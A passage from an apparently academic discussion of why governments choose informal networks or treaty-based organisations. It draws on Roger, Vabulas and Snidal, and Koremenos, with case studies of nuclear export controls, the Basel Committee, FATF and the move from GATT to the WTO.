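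Verdier's case studies cover the Basel Committee, a similar network of securities regulators, and another of competition authorities. Verdier (2013) later described uneven results in finance. Networks had produced detailed rules on bank capital, but for a long time they had made negligible progress on insurance, hedge funds and credit rating agencies. This pattern fits his objection, though it could have other causes. For example, many governments regulated hedge funds only lightly before 2008, so there were few national rules for a network to coordinate.

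A reply on the law blog Opinio Juris, *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), summarises Verdier as claiming that members can ignore a network because it can't make them do anything unpalatable. The reply defends networks by listing achievements such as standards for bank capital and accounting, and agreements under which countries recognise each other's regulation of medicines. The list shows that networks can produce standards and agreements, but not how far members changed their behaviour. Verdier had already warned that lawyers may assume networks are effective because they produce so many standards.

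If governments in an informal network can't agree whose banks should bear the cost of a rule, they will have the same dispute when they negotiate a treaty. Fearon's argument implies that they will bargain even harder over a treaty, because they expect its terms to last. A network's failure to settle a dispute is therefore weak evidence that a formal organisation would have settled it.

National leaders can also help a network out of a deadlock. After the 2008 crisis, governments had the Basel Committee and other networks write some of the most demanding financial reforms under the G20's direction. Leaders can trade concessions on different subjects and overrule a reluctant supervisor at home, so they can make up for the network's specialisation. It is harder for them to provide enforcement. The G20 can ask the Financial Stability Board to monitor what countries do, but neither body can legally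 compel a member to comply. Verdier's objection is therefore stronger for enforcement problems than for distribution problems.

### Four kinds of cost

Kenneth Abbott and Benjamin Faude group informal organisations, transgovernmental networks and public–private partnerships as "low-cost institutions". They argue that such bodies on average take far fewer resources to create, run, change and leave than treaty-based ones, and that they restrict states' sovereignty less.

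Creating a body involves bargaining, legal drafting and ratification, and running it requires meetings, staff and money. How hard it is to change depends on how many governments have to approve, and on whether their legislatures have to as well. Informal finance groups have changed easily. According to Vabulas and Snidal, a Group of 22 formed in 1997 to discuss the international financial system, a Group of 33 replaced it in 1999, and the G20 replaced that group the same year. Changing a treaty-based body twice so quickly would have been very difficult.

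A government can leave an informal group by no longer turning up, without breaking any law and usually without giving notice. This makes joining less risky, but it also makes the group less able to hold a member that is tempted to cheat. If a state that leaves loses only the cooperation it would lose anyway by cheating, membership adds no deterrent.

An agreement that is hard to join isn't always hard to leave. Governments spent six years negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it has the withdrawal clause common in arms control and requires only three months' notice. Supervisors can adopt an informal banking standard without ratification, but abandoning it may be expensive once banks have rebuilt their systems around it. Anyone designing a body should therefore ask whether the obstacle is the difficulty of joining or of leaving. If governments mainly fear being trapped, a treaty with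 an easy exit may satisfy them, but an exit clause won't help if they can't get anything through their legislatures.

Abbott and Faude also conclude that states will not always wait until they have failed to use or reform an existing institution before creating a new one. Earlier research described founding an institution as a last resort, which makes sense if every new institution needs a treaty. But when a new group takes little money or effort to set up, governments can try one out and drop it if it fails. Abbott and Faude acknowledge that low-cost institutions are poorly suited to creating and enforcing binding commitments. They also warn that having too many makes governance more complex, because it becomes less obvious which body should lead on a problem.

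### What a delay is worth

When a problem is urgent, a weaker informal network can serve governments better than a treaty because it starts sooner. As an invented example, suppose a treaty takes five years to negotiate and ratify and then produces benefits of 10 a year after running costs. A network takes one year to set up and then produces 4 a year on the same basis. Once both are operating, the treaty has produced 10(*t* − 5) after *t* years and the network 4(*t* − 1). The treaty's total catches up when *t* is 46/6, or about 7.7 years.

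| Years from the start | Total from the network | Total from the treaty | Total from the network, then the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 | 20 | 10 | 26 |
| 7.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 42.7 |
| 10 | 36 | 50 | 66 |

If a new technology will make the rules obsolete six years from the start, the network is better, with 20 against the treaty's 10. If the rules will be useful for ten years, the treaty is better, with 50 against the network's 36.

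The basic comparison does not discount future benefits. If governments discount them by 10 percent a year, the treaty takes about nine years to catch up with the network. The comparison also assumes that the negotiations succeed. If the chance of a treaty is only 50 percent, its expected benefit falls to 5 a year and it needs 21 years to overtake the network. If the chance is 40 percent or less, the treaty never overtakes the network.

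Governments could also set up the network while they negotiate the treaty, then switch over after five years. The last column of the table shows that this would gain them 16 compared with waiting for the treaty. But the network could make a treaty seem less urgent and so delay it. Each extra year of delay would reduce the gain by 6, the difference between what the two arrangements produce in a year, so starting with the network stops being worthwhile if it delays the treaty by more than about 2.7 years.

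An institution can remain useful after its rules go out of date. If its treaty lets it update technical rules by vote, as the International Civil Aviation Organization's does, the benefits may continue after the six years. A network could probably update its rules more easily, but its members could also ignore the new rules more easily.

If some of the harm is irreversible, a weak rule in the second year could prevent damage that a strong rule in the sixth year would come too late to stop. Adding up equal yearly benefits would therefore undervalue the network.

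The network's yearly benefit of 4 is the most doubtful figure in the example. It is plausible if governments mainly need to share information or agree on a common standard. But if each government would secretly break any limit that nobody inspects, the network may produce nothing, in which case starting four years earlier would be no advantage.

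## When power, domestic politics or existing bodies decide

Governments may know which form would suit a problem and still choose another, so the problem alone may not explain their choice. Officials may prefer a form that protects their own authority, a powerful state may insist on another, or an existing organisation may be good enough that nobody wants to build a better one.

### Who negotiates for a state

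Roger argues that the form of a body depends partly on which officials negotiate it. Ministries such as the US State Department and Treasury answer to elected politicians, who may soon be out of office. The leaders of independent agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, have fixed terms and more freedom to make their own decisions.

Roger expects politicians to prefer treaties because signing one makes them look like leaders and because the next government will find a treaty harder to abandon. Regulators usually prefer informal bodies because a treaty would involve legislators, lawyers and diplomats, any of whom might interfere with an agency's work. But if regulators ignore a problem that crosses borders, politicians may step in. An informal body lets regulators deal with the problem and stay in charge of it.

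Neither politicians nor regulators always get what they want. Politicians who expect to lose a ratification vote may settle for an informal body, which pleases some of their supporters and bypasses their opponents. Regulators lose control when ministries join the delegation. American and European competition authorities, for example, had long preferred to cooperate informally. As competition policy began to overlap with trade in the 1980s, trade and foreign ministries became more involved and were more willing to take the subject to the WTO. Resistance from developing countries eventually ended the attempt to do so.

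Treaties can be hard to ratify. The US Constitution requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 vote, 34 can block a treaty. A president who can count on only 60 senators has a reason to avoid a treaty, even if it would work best. This rule makes informal arrangements more attractive, but presidents can also make binding agreements without the Senate's approval.

Domestic opposition also shaped the trade system after the Second World War. Governments had planned an International Trade Organization, but American interest groups opposed it and control of Congress changed, so US policymakers built up GATT instead. GATT contained binding trade rules, but governments had not set it up as an organisation, and Roger classes it as informal. European governments may have wanted something more formal, but the United States was so important to the postwar economy that they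 had to accept GATT.

When governments disagree about whether a body should be formal or informal, Roger expects the outcome to favour those with the most bargaining power. Like Fearon, he thinks a government has more power if it can manage without a deal. It can also gain power by making the existing situation worse for the others, for example by going ahead without them. Power matters less when governments agree. Central banks and regulators dominated the talks that created the Basel Committee, and since they all wanted to protect their independence, nobody had to impose an informal design.

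### How Roger tested the argument

Roger examined 90 organisations that 25 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, created among themselves between 1950 and 2005. He used lists of the people who negotiated each one to measure how far independent agencies had led the talks, scoring delegates from independent agencies 1 and all others −1. He averaged each country's scores and weighted the averages by the size of its economy, a rough measure of bargaining power.

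Suppose two countries found a body, and one has 75 percent of their combined GDP. Three of the larger economy's four delegates come from independent agencies, so its average is 0.5. The smaller economy sends only ministry officials, so its average is −1. The body's score is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × (−1), or 0.125, which means agencies slightly outweigh ministries.

He measured domestic constraints with an existing index of how many actors in a political system can veto a decision, again weighted by GDP. He also included features of the problem, such as uncertainty, urgency and the temptation to cheat. The table shows the four factors that had a statistically significant effect in his main model. Each figure is the approximate effect of raising that factor by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies.

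| Factor | Change in the probability that a body is informal |
|---|---|
| Independent agencies lead the talks | +20 percentage points |
| Domestic constraints | +13 percentage points |
| Temptation to cheat | −15 percentage points |
| Need for secrecy | −9 percentage points |

The result for cheating supports rational design theory, because states tempted to cheat have more use for an independent monitor. The result for secrecy contradicts the usual claim that states choose informal bodies to keep information private. Uncertainty and urgency had no clear effect, although the theory suggests both should favour informality.

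Those failures may partly reflect crude measurement. Roger counted every body that dealt with security or monetary issues as needing secrecy, and he rated uncertainty by subject, so all trade bodies got the same rating. Governments' actual worries about a particular agreement could have been quite different from what these categories imply.

The finding about independent agencies has a different weakness, which is that governments might let regulators lead when cheating is unlikely. The nature of the problem would then explain both the delegation and the informal design. Roger therefore compared bodies that faced similar domestic constraints, temptations to cheat and needs for secrecy. Where agencies played an above-average role, the probability of an informal body was 27 to 35 percentage points higher, depending on the method. The highest estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about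 20 points. The comparison also can't rule out that governments sent regulators because they had already decided on an informal body.

Habit may matter too. Groups of states that had created more informal bodies were slightly more likely to create another. When Roger controlled for this, his coefficient for independent agencies fell by about a third but remained statistically significant.

Detailed histories can help establish cause because they show what officials wanted before they settled on a form. In his 2016 dissertation, *Soft governance*, Roger traced the origins of the IMF, GATT and the International Competition Network and concluded that domestic politics and state power mattered more than the characteristics of the problem.

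The statistical results apply only to rich democracies. Roger warns that the same mechanisms may not operate under authoritarian governments, whose rulers face different domestic constraints and whose agencies are often independent only in name. His findings are therefore a better guide to what the United States or Germany might accept than to what China might.

### Informal influence inside formal organisations

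A powerful state can join a formal organisation and still avoid much of the control that the rules seem to give other members. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) cites the political scientist Randall Stone's argument that powerful states can use informal means to control existing institutions. Stone's best-known example is the IMF. In his account, the leading state usually lets the formal procedures decide but intervenes when its vital interests are at stake. Weaker members tolerate this because they get more say in ordinary decisions, and because the organisation would be much less useful to them if the leading state left.

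Some informal influence is easy to see, such as the traditions that an American runs the World Bank and a European runs the IMF, which Vabulas and Snidal (2020) mention in *Informal IGOs as Mediators of Power Shifts*. Other influence would be harder to detect from a treaty. For example, an inspectorate that relied on one member for most of its satellite images might struggle to investigate that member, even if every state had an equal vote.

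If Stone is right, a powerful government may find a formal organisation more acceptable than its rules suggest, because it expects to get its way on the decisions it cares about most. Weaker governments should also value their formal votes less than they would if those votes always decided the outcome. Morse and Keohane add that informal control has limits, because established practices can block even powerful states. Those states then often take the issue to a different multilateral body.

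### When the balance of power is changing

Formal organisations tend to preserve the balance of power that existed when states founded them. Suppose a country has 20 percent of the world economy and expects to have 30 percent in ten years. It has little reason to accept a treaty that fixes its voting share at 20 percent. A declining power may want such a treaty because it would lock in its current share. An informal group lets the two countries cooperate now and revisit their status later.

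Vabulas and Snidal argue that informal bodies are useful to both rising and established states during a shift in power. It may be unclear whether the shift is permanent, or whether the rising state wants modest reforms or a new international order. Regular meetings help leaders judge one another's intentions, and an informal group can add or drop members more easily than a formal organisation. For example, the G7 admitted Russia in 1997, becoming the G8, and expelled it after the 2014 invasion of Crimea.

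In their account, established powers first use informal groups such as the G7 to coordinate with like-minded states. Rising powers form their own groups to demand more influence. The leaders of Brazil, Russia, India and China, later joined by South Africa, used their BRICS summits to criticise the distribution of votes in the IMF and the World Bank. They also created the New Development Bank, based in Shanghai. Eventually both sides need each other's cooperation, so they meet in groups such as the G20.

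To check this sequence, Vabulas and Snidal looked at informal bodies that included the United States, China or both. Of those created after 1990, 35 percent included the United States but not China, 29 percent included China but not the United States, and 35 percent included both. Bodies with the United States but not China fell from 50 percent of the total in 1990 to 40 percent in 2015, and new bodies that included both became more common after 2008. The timing broadly fits their argument, but they call the data only suggestive.

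Their classification is also a weak guide to motives. They count a group that includes China but not the United States as an attempt to redistribute power, which covers China's summits with Japan and South Korea. Both are American allies, and neighbouring countries have plenty of other reasons to meet.

The same shift can paralyse formal organisations. Biedermann and Stephen, in *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance*, use the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia could veto any action by the UN Security Council, so governments that wanted to help Ukraine formed the Ukraine Defence Contact Group that April. It now has 57 member states plus the European Union. Giving the group a treaty and a secretariat would not have removed Russia's veto in the Security Council.

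### Starting from what already exists

Governments rarely design an institution from scratch. *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, by Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, argues that governments consider four options in order and stop at the first that is good enough.

1. They use the institution that already deals with the subject. When a new virus appears, for example, they turn to the WHO.
2. If several existing institutions could do the job, they select one. The United States and Mexico might take a trade dispute to the WTO or to a regional trade body.
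3. If none of these is adequate, they change an institution's basic rules, as European governments have done by revising the EU's treaties.
4. If that fails too, they create a new institution. This is most likely after a major crisis or a breakdown of the old system, such as the Second World War.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that these options have net values of 4, 6, 7 and 9 to a government. A government that compared them all would create a new institution. One that considered them in order and accepted the first worth at least 5 would stop at the second option. Jupille and colleagues assume that governments behave more like the latter because they can't foresee the consequences of every choice. This assumption, known as bounded rationality, implies that an existing body will often keep a job that a new one could do better.

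When governments do create a formal body, it can take a long time. By the middle of the nineteenth century, merchants in Egypt were calling for a system to resolve international commercial disputes. After very long negotiations among the leading trading nations, the Mixed Courts opened in 1876. They lasted until 1949, through a British occupation and two world wars.

Limited foresight can make agreement easier as well as harder. Jupille and colleagues point out that governments may bargain less fiercely than Fearon expects if they can't predict who will gain. But they may also miss an agreement that would benefit everyone because they don't look far enough to find it.

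When governments give a new problem to an existing body, they may end up with a legal form that nobody chose for that problem. A treaty-based organisation comes with its staff and voting rules, even if a regular meeting of experts would have been enough. An informal group may have no inspectors when the problem requires them.

The sequence probably fits treaty-based organisations better than informal ones. Abbott and Faude argue that states may try informal organisations before an existing institution has failed. A new group of ministers is therefore evidence that governments wanted to meet, but doesn't prove that they had given up on the older organisation.

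### Moving to another body or founding a rival

Governments that are unhappy with a multilateral institution can challenge it through another one instead of accepting it or acting alone. Morse and Keohane call this "contested multilateralism". They may move the issue to an existing body, which is called regime shifting, or found a new one, which Morse and Keohane call competitive regime creation.

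Intellectual property shows how regime shifting works. In the early 1980s, American companies persuaded the US government that patents needed stronger international protection. The World Intellectual Property Organization was the obvious place to negotiate, but every member had one vote there and developing countries wanted weaker standards for themselves. Developed countries moved the issue to the GATT trade talks. Developing countries had expected those talks to deal mainly with counterfeit goods, but they then had to accept the WTO's agreement on intellectual property or lose the benefits of lower tariffs.

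Competitive regime creation takes more work, but the founders can choose the members and the rules. Developing countries led negotiations on the 2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety because they wanted more freedom to regulate genetically modified organisms than they expected to have under the WTO. In global health, donor governments, international organisations and private foundations challenged the WHO's dominant role by creating bodies such as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Dissatisfaction with an existing organisation helps to explain why governments found a new one, but it doesn't determine whether the new one has a treaty.

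A rival institution is unlikely to appear every time governments are dissatisfied with an existing one. In the process Morse and Keohane describe, a coalition first tries and fails to change the institution from within. If the coalition has no realistic alternative, the institution stays as it is. If it has one and can convincingly threaten to use it, the institution should normally adapt. Open competition becomes possible when others don't believe the threat, or when states or officials with a veto refuse to give way.

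A dispute over UN sanctions shows why credible threats matter. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council put many people suspected of links to terrorism on a sanctions list and required states to freeze their assets. The people listed had no proper way to appeal. Sweden failed to get three of its citizens removed through the Council's own process, and succeeded only after negotiating directly with the United States. The Council made few changes until 2008, when the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that implemented the sanctions. The Council then created an independent ombudsperson in 2009 and strengthened the office in 2011, after a second adverse ruling in Europe.

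The challenger here was a court that could make the sanctions unenforceable in 27 countries. Few coalitions of governments can make a threat like that. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* suggests that states can make their threats believable through competition between institutions. This competition reduces the benefits of cooperation in the short run, so states that accept the loss show that they are serious. The other side may then make concessions, which can leave both better off in the long run. A rival body could therefore lead to a settlement, but it could also leave two weak institutions instead of one.

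### Can rational design theory include power and politics?

Rational institutionalists reply that their rational design approach is compatible with explanations based on preferences or power. Its core assumption is that people and governments pursue their goals consistently and choose institutions accordingly. For example, a regulator may want to protect her independence, and a president may want to avoid a Senate vote. Analysts can also include differences in bargaining power and the influence of existing organisations.

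The reply defends the general approach convincingly. Duncan Snidal co-wrote the original conjectures, the study of informal bodies during power shifts, and the book on how governments choose among existing institutions. Roger's theory also starts with a cooperation problem and officials who want something from it. But the original conjectures left out domestic politics, so the general approach can be right even where the conjectures' predictions fail.

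A theory that allows for any preference can explain any outcome after the fact. If governments choose an informal body, an analyst can always say that somebody must have wanted one. To make the theory testable, the analyst has to state in advance whose preferences matter and which form they favour. The table lists possible ways to tell the main explanations apart.

| Explanation | The form should change when | Evidence against it |
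|---|---|---|
| Fit with the problem | The temptation to cheat or another feature of the problem changes | Similar problems lead to different forms |
| Domestic politics | Different officials take the lead, or approval at home becomes easier or harder | Negotiators ignore ratification and their own autonomy |
| Power | The states best able to do without a deal want something different | Those states oppose the form and fail to stop it |
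| Existing bodies | An existing institution breaks down or becomes deadlocked | Governments found a new formal body without considering the old ones |

Roger notes that regional bodies dealing with money laundering, banking or measurement standards often differ in formality, although they deal with similar problems. That counts against the idea that the problem alone determines a body's form, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is correct. The best evidence would come from cases where the problem stays the same while something else changes, such as which party controls the legislature. Negotiating records would also help, especially if they include designs that governments rejected.

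More than one explanation may be right in the same case. Most authors covered in a review of research on informal governance, summarised by the Geneva Graduate Institute, found support for several explanations. For example, domestic opposition might rule out a treaty, while the temptation to cheat leads governments to give an informal body a stronger monitoring system.

These theories bear mainly on what governments will accept, so their questions come after an analyst has worked out what the problem needs:

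- Which ministries or agencies will negotiate for the most important states, and what would each gain or lose from a treaty?
- What domestic approval would the body need, and who could block it?
- Which states could manage best without an agreement, and what informal influence would they have if they joined?
- Does any major power expect to be in a stronger position later, and would it therefore refuse to fix its voting share now?
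- Which existing institution will governments try first, and what would have to go wrong before they looked elsewhere?
- Who might found a rival body, and would anyone believe the threat?

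## Checking the criteria against past choices

If the obstacle to cooperation shapes the form that governments choose, we should see the effect in large collections of agreements and in comparisons of bodies that work on the same subject. Three data sets allow a broad check, though each covers only some of governments' options.

| | Koremenos's treaties | Vabulas and Snidal's informal bodies | Roger's informal bodies |
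|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Treaties registered with the UN | Groups with neither a treaty nor a secretariat | Bodies with a non-binding founding agreement, with or without a secretariat |
| Number | 234, chosen at random | 149 | 260 |
| Who takes part | Two or more states | Three or more states, through people who can commit their governments | States, including single ministries and agencies |
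| What it misses | Informal deals and failed negotiations | Two-state groups and any body with its own staff | Anything after 2010 |

### What the large samples show

Koremenos picked her treaties at random from four fields: economics, the environment, human rights and security. They are therefore more representative than the cases in the eight companion studies of rational design. About half of her treaties contain a procedure for settling disputes, and such procedures are more common where states face harder problems, such as a strong temptation to cheat. That fits the idea that states delegate more when promises are harder to trust. But the sample includes only treaties, so it can't show when governments decide against signing one.

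The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an awkward case because it has no formal provisions for punishing a breach, although its parties face severe enforcement problems. Koremenos (2011) discusses this case and argues that governments sometimes leave out a useful provision on purpose, to keep some flexibility or to bring in very different parties, and that everyone understands punishment is still possible. This is plausible here, because the IAEA's Board can report a breach to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. But if applied freely, the argument would make the theory impossible to refute, since treaties would support it whether or not they included penalties.

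Vabulas and Snidal built their list by starting from a yearbook of international organisations and following leads from one group to the next. They left out coalitions inside formal organisations, such as the Friends of Fish in the WTO. They warn that the list may favour groups that are well established, large or from rich countries, because these are better documented.

Vabulas and Snidal find that informal bodies deal mainly with security far more often than formal ones do. They think this contradicts rational design theory, which they read as predicting binding and formal arrangements whenever the stakes are high. But the theory's conjectures are about the temptation to cheat, not the size of the stakes. Allies that share intelligence on terrorists have a lot at stake but little reason to deceive each other. The comparison also leaves out the best-known binding security commitments, because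 US–Soviet arms treaties had only two parties and the 1963 test-ban treaty created no organisation.

On Roger's list, a body counts as informal if its founding agreement is not legally binding, even if it has a permanent staff. Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, a forum on trade and investment, is on the list but fails Vabulas and Snidal's test because it has a secretariat in Singapore. The list includes yearly membership records for 244 of the 260 bodies.

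Conjecture C3 predicts that larger groups will centralise more, so bodies with secretariats should have more members. In Vabulas and Snidal's data, informal bodies average 24 members and formal ones 37. But the medians in Roger's data for 2000 are close, at 14 for informal bodies and 16 for formal ones. A few nearly universal organisations, such as the UN, raise the formal average. The prediction therefore holds mainly for very large groups. Thirteen percent of formal organisations have more than 100 members, compared with 4 percent of informal ones.

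Both lists suggest that a body's form depends on who is cooperating as well as on the problem. The eight members of the former G8 each belong to between 47 and 59 informal bodies, more than any other states. In Roger's data, the informal share of a state's memberships ranges from less than 10 percent to 67 percent. Western European and North American governments join more informal bodies than Asian governments do, even as a share of all their memberships, although scholars often describe Asian governments as unusually fond of informality. African governments join relatively few. Vabulas and Snidal suggest that African governments may prefer formal organisations because these offer technical help, aid and attractive jobs.

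States also form more separate clusters in informal bodies than in formal ones. Governments that share few bodies have fewer chances to trade concessions, and less reason to fear that breaking a promise in one group will hurt them in another. The cause of the clustering is unclear. Like-minded states may be forming their own groups, or very different states may be choosing informality because they can't agree on anything more binding.

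### Predictions for six bodies

Large samples of international bodies mix very different subjects. Bodies that work on the same subject deal with similar technology and many of the same governments, so it is easier to trace their differences to their tasks. *Organization without delegation* uses a paired case comparison to illustrate the advantages it claims for informal bodies. This is weaker evidence than a test, which needs a prediction that could be wrong. The table below applies the criteria from earlier sections to six bodies, using only the task and the obstacle.

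| Body and task | Main obstacle | What the criteria predict |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards: check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use | Large gains from secret cheating | Binding rights of access and independent inspectors |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group: restrict nuclear exports | Exporters want the sales that others refuse, and the technology changes | Rules that are easy to update, with some outside check on exports |
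| Proliferation Security Initiative: intercept weapons shipments | Coordination at short notice | An informal group with good contacts |
| IMF: lend to countries in financial trouble | Contributors want control over their money, and borrowers want fair treatment | A treaty, a permanent staff and more votes for large contributors |
| Basel Committee: set standards for banks | Disagreement over whose banks bear the cost, then a temptation to apply the rules loosely | Bargaining across several issues and an independent monitor |
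| Financial Action Task Force: stop money laundering | Lax countries attract money, and criminals need only one | Monitoring and penalties, probably under a treaty |

Anyone who writes such predictions today already knows what governments built, so a match is weaker evidence than it seems and is less informative than a mismatch.

### Nuclear control

The IAEA has the binding rules and inspectors that the criteria call for, but its history fits the criteria less well because its inspectorate is older than the commitment it is now best known for checking. The agency began work in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and promoting nuclear energy was one of its main purposes. Most states agreed to inspection of all their declared nuclear material only after they had joined the treaty.

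Governments also accepted less inspection than the problem required. Under the standard agreements, inspectors concentrated on the material and sites that a state had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while under safeguards. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each state decides whether to accept it. The criteria correctly predict that states would create an inspectorate, but they don't predict how much access governments would give it.

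The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of meetings among seven exporting countries after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Its members agree on guidelines by consensus, and each applies them through its own export licences. The group has no treaty, which makes its technical lists easier to update. Vabulas and Snidal add that governments may want to publicise standards for nuclear exports while keeping secret the information needed to apply them.

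The Nuclear Suppliers Group does not have the predicted outside check, however. Members tell one another when they refuse an export, so that the buyer can't turn to a competitor, but no independent body inspects their licensing records. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, members used this flexibility to exempt India from one of the group's main export conditions, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

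Restricting membership to exporters also had a drawback. In the late 1970s governments held a wider study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, and *Organization without delegation* attributes the need for it partly to the suppliers' group having too few members. A small group may agree on export limits more easily, but it can't settle what importing countries should get in return.

The Missile Technology Control Regime has a similar form. Its 35 members follow a common export policy for a detailed list of equipment and technology, though they have no legal obligation to do so. Informal groups may suit export controls. Governments may also have copied a form they already knew, in which case the two cases are not independent evidence.

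The Proliferation Security Initiative fits the prediction best. The United States launched it in 2003, and it has no legal status, secretariat or headquarters. Supporters decide case by case whether to take part in an exercise, so they make few promises that they might later want to break. Vabulas and Snidal report that its membership has grown sevenfold and that it has organised significant seizures. Those seizures are weak evidence of its success rate, because nobody knows how many shipments got through. The initiative also gives its supporters no new legal right to stop ships, and China has not joined.

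Differences in form may partly reflect when governments created each body. Manulak and Snidal argue that new communication technologies made informal governance easier and more practical. Officials could coordinate interceptions by phone and email in 2003, but governments might have needed a permanent office to do so in 1957.

Governments may also have chosen each body's form with the other bodies in mind. Kaplow (2015) argues that overlapping institutions reduce uncertainty about what states want. The full set of bodies a government joins or avoids reveals more about its intentions than its signature on the Non-Proliferation Treaty alone. If he is right, an informal group that would achieve little alone can still be useful alongside a treaty, and judging each body separately will miss part of its value.

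### Finance

The IMF has the predicted treaty, staff and weighted votes, but American power shaped the details. Koremenos and colleagues describe how US negotiators at the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, where governments designed the Fund, capped the largest contribution at what Congress would authorise. Since votes depended on contributions, no other state could have more control than the United States.

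The criteria fit the Basel Committee less well. In 1988 the committee set the minimum capital that banks must hold against losses at 8 percent of their risk-adjusted assets. Holding more capital can make a bank less profitable, so a supervisor who applies the standard loosely can help her country's banks compete. That is a good reason for an outside check, yet the committee began regular public assessments of members' rules only in 2012, after the financial crisis. Roger's argument that regulators choose informal bodies to protect their independence explains the delay better than the incentive to apply the standard loosely does. The members could add monitoring without a treaty once they wanted it.

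The prediction about legal form fails most clearly for the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 set it up in 1989 without a treaty, and E-International Relations, a website for students and scholars, classes it as an informal intergovernmental organisation. The FATF's recommendations are not legally binding, even though a government may attract foreign deposits by ignoring them.

FATF can still put strong pressure on governments. Teams drawn mostly from other countries assess each country's laws and how well it applies them, and FATF publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere then check transactions with those countries more closely or refuse them, because their own regulators may fine them for handling criminal money. In the repeated-game model, FATF shortens the detection lag and banks impose much of the punishment.

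Pakistan is an example of this pressure. FATF put the country on its list for increased monitoring in 2018 and removed it in 2022, after Pakistan had passed new laws and increased its efforts against terrorist financing. It is uncertain how much FATF contributed to these changes, because Pakistan also needed loans from the IMF, which wanted similar changes.

FATF is also a counterexample to the conjecture that states will restrict membership when enforcement problems are severe. It began as a small group, but its members couldn't stop money laundering by acting alone while criminals used banks in other countries. Its secretariat helped to create regional bodies on the same model, and more than 200 countries and territories have now committed to FATF's standards.

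A non-binding body can do all this only under unusual conditions. Banks have their own reasons to act on the lists, and FATF's members include the main financial centres, which other countries can't easily avoid. FATF also relies on formal law and organisations. UN rules require states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, and the IMF and the World Bank use FATF's standards in their assessments. A group that published a similar list without this support could not expect the same response.

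### How long informal bodies last

If informal bodies were mainly a step towards formal organisations, most of the older ones should have become formal by now. Vabulas and Snidal traced what had happened by 2017 to the 149 informal bodies they studied.

| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still had neither a treaty nor a secretariat | 94 | 63% |
| Added a secretariat only | 21 | 14% |
| Added a treaty only | 4 | 3% |
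| Added both | 11 | 7% |
| Ended without a replacement | 19 | 13% |

Among the bodies that governments made more formal, thirty-two gained a secretariat and only fifteen gained a treaty. Growing workloads may prompt formalisation more often than a need for binding promises does, but the data do not record governments' motives.

The 11 bodies that gained both a treaty and a secretariat took more than 20 years on average to do so. The inter-American system, which took 122 years to become the Organization of American States, accounts for about 11 of those years. Even so, the process is usually slow. The 94 bodies that stayed informal were 19 years old on average, so some of them may still become formal. Vabulas and Snidal know of no formal organisation that became informal.

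The count of 11 also depends on how cases are coded. Vabulas and Snidal include the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which grew out of a series of Cold War conferences. It has a permanent secretariat, but most lawyers regard its founding documents as non-binding, so it is still informal by Roger's test.

Only 13 percent of informal bodies had ended without a replacement, compared with 34 percent of the formal organisations that states created between 1815 and 2015. But informal bodies are younger on average, so they have had less time to fail. Vabulas and Snidal also count a body as having ended only after ten years without activity, so a group that last met in 2010 would still count as existing in 2017. If five years of inactivity are enough, the informal share rises to 18 percent.

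Informal groups probably survive partly because their members can give them a new purpose. Germany, France and Poland created the Weimar Triangle in 1991 to help with political reconciliation, and ten years later used it to support Poland's entry into the European Union. Relations cooled after Poland's 2015 election, and in 2018 Angela Merkel tried to revive the group to discuss energy, Russia and refugees. A formal organisation might have needed a new mandate each time. But a group that survives this way may not have achieved its original purpose.

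The Shanghai Five shows how informal cooperation can prepare the way for a formal organisation. China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan began annual summits in 1996. Vabulas and Snidal say informality suited the group because internal differences, including old border disputes, prevented deeper commitments. They also credit the summits with helping to settle border disputes. In 2001 the five governments and Uzbekistan founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and they signed its charter the following year. The summits may therefore have removed one of the obstacles to a formal organisation.

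### From GATT to the WTO

GATT is the best-known informal body to have become a formal organisation, but it is a poor model for groups with only voluntary rules, because its trade rules were binding from the start. According to Vabulas and Snidal (2011), it operated as an informal body for 47 years, using a secretariat and structures that governments had planned for the failed International Trade Organization.

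They attribute the change to learning. Trade rules restrict what governments can do at home, and in 1947 nobody knew how well cooperation would work, so governments began with very little structure. They strengthened it as they learned the benefits of cooperation and wanted more enforcement. Koremenos and colleagues add that successful cooperation can change what governments want. As trade grows, exporters gain influence at home and industries that want protection lose it.

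The criteria predict a move in this direction. After cutting tariffs, governments could still protect their industries with subsidies or product standards, which are harder for other countries to detect and judge. The Uruguay Round also extended the rules to services and intellectual property. As commitments became deeper and more complicated, it mattered more that a government accused of cheating could block the ruling against it. This fits well with Downs and colleagues' argument that deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement.

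The criteria don't explain the timing. Governments had reasons to cheat in 1947 too, and they planned a full trade organisation until domestic opposition in the United States stopped it. By the 1980s, the United States was increasingly judging other countries' trade practices for itself and threatening to retaliate. Other governments could hope that a stronger dispute system would restrain it. Developing countries had little choice but to accept the whole package. Learning, domestic politics and power all contributed, so the 47-year gap doesn't show how long governments take to learn.

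Few informal bodies start with GATT's advantages, which were binding rules, a working staff and an existing plan for an organisation. The World Trade Organization, which replaced it, was also less secure than it looked in 1995, since the United States later disabled its appeals system by blocking appointments.

### The risk of working backwards

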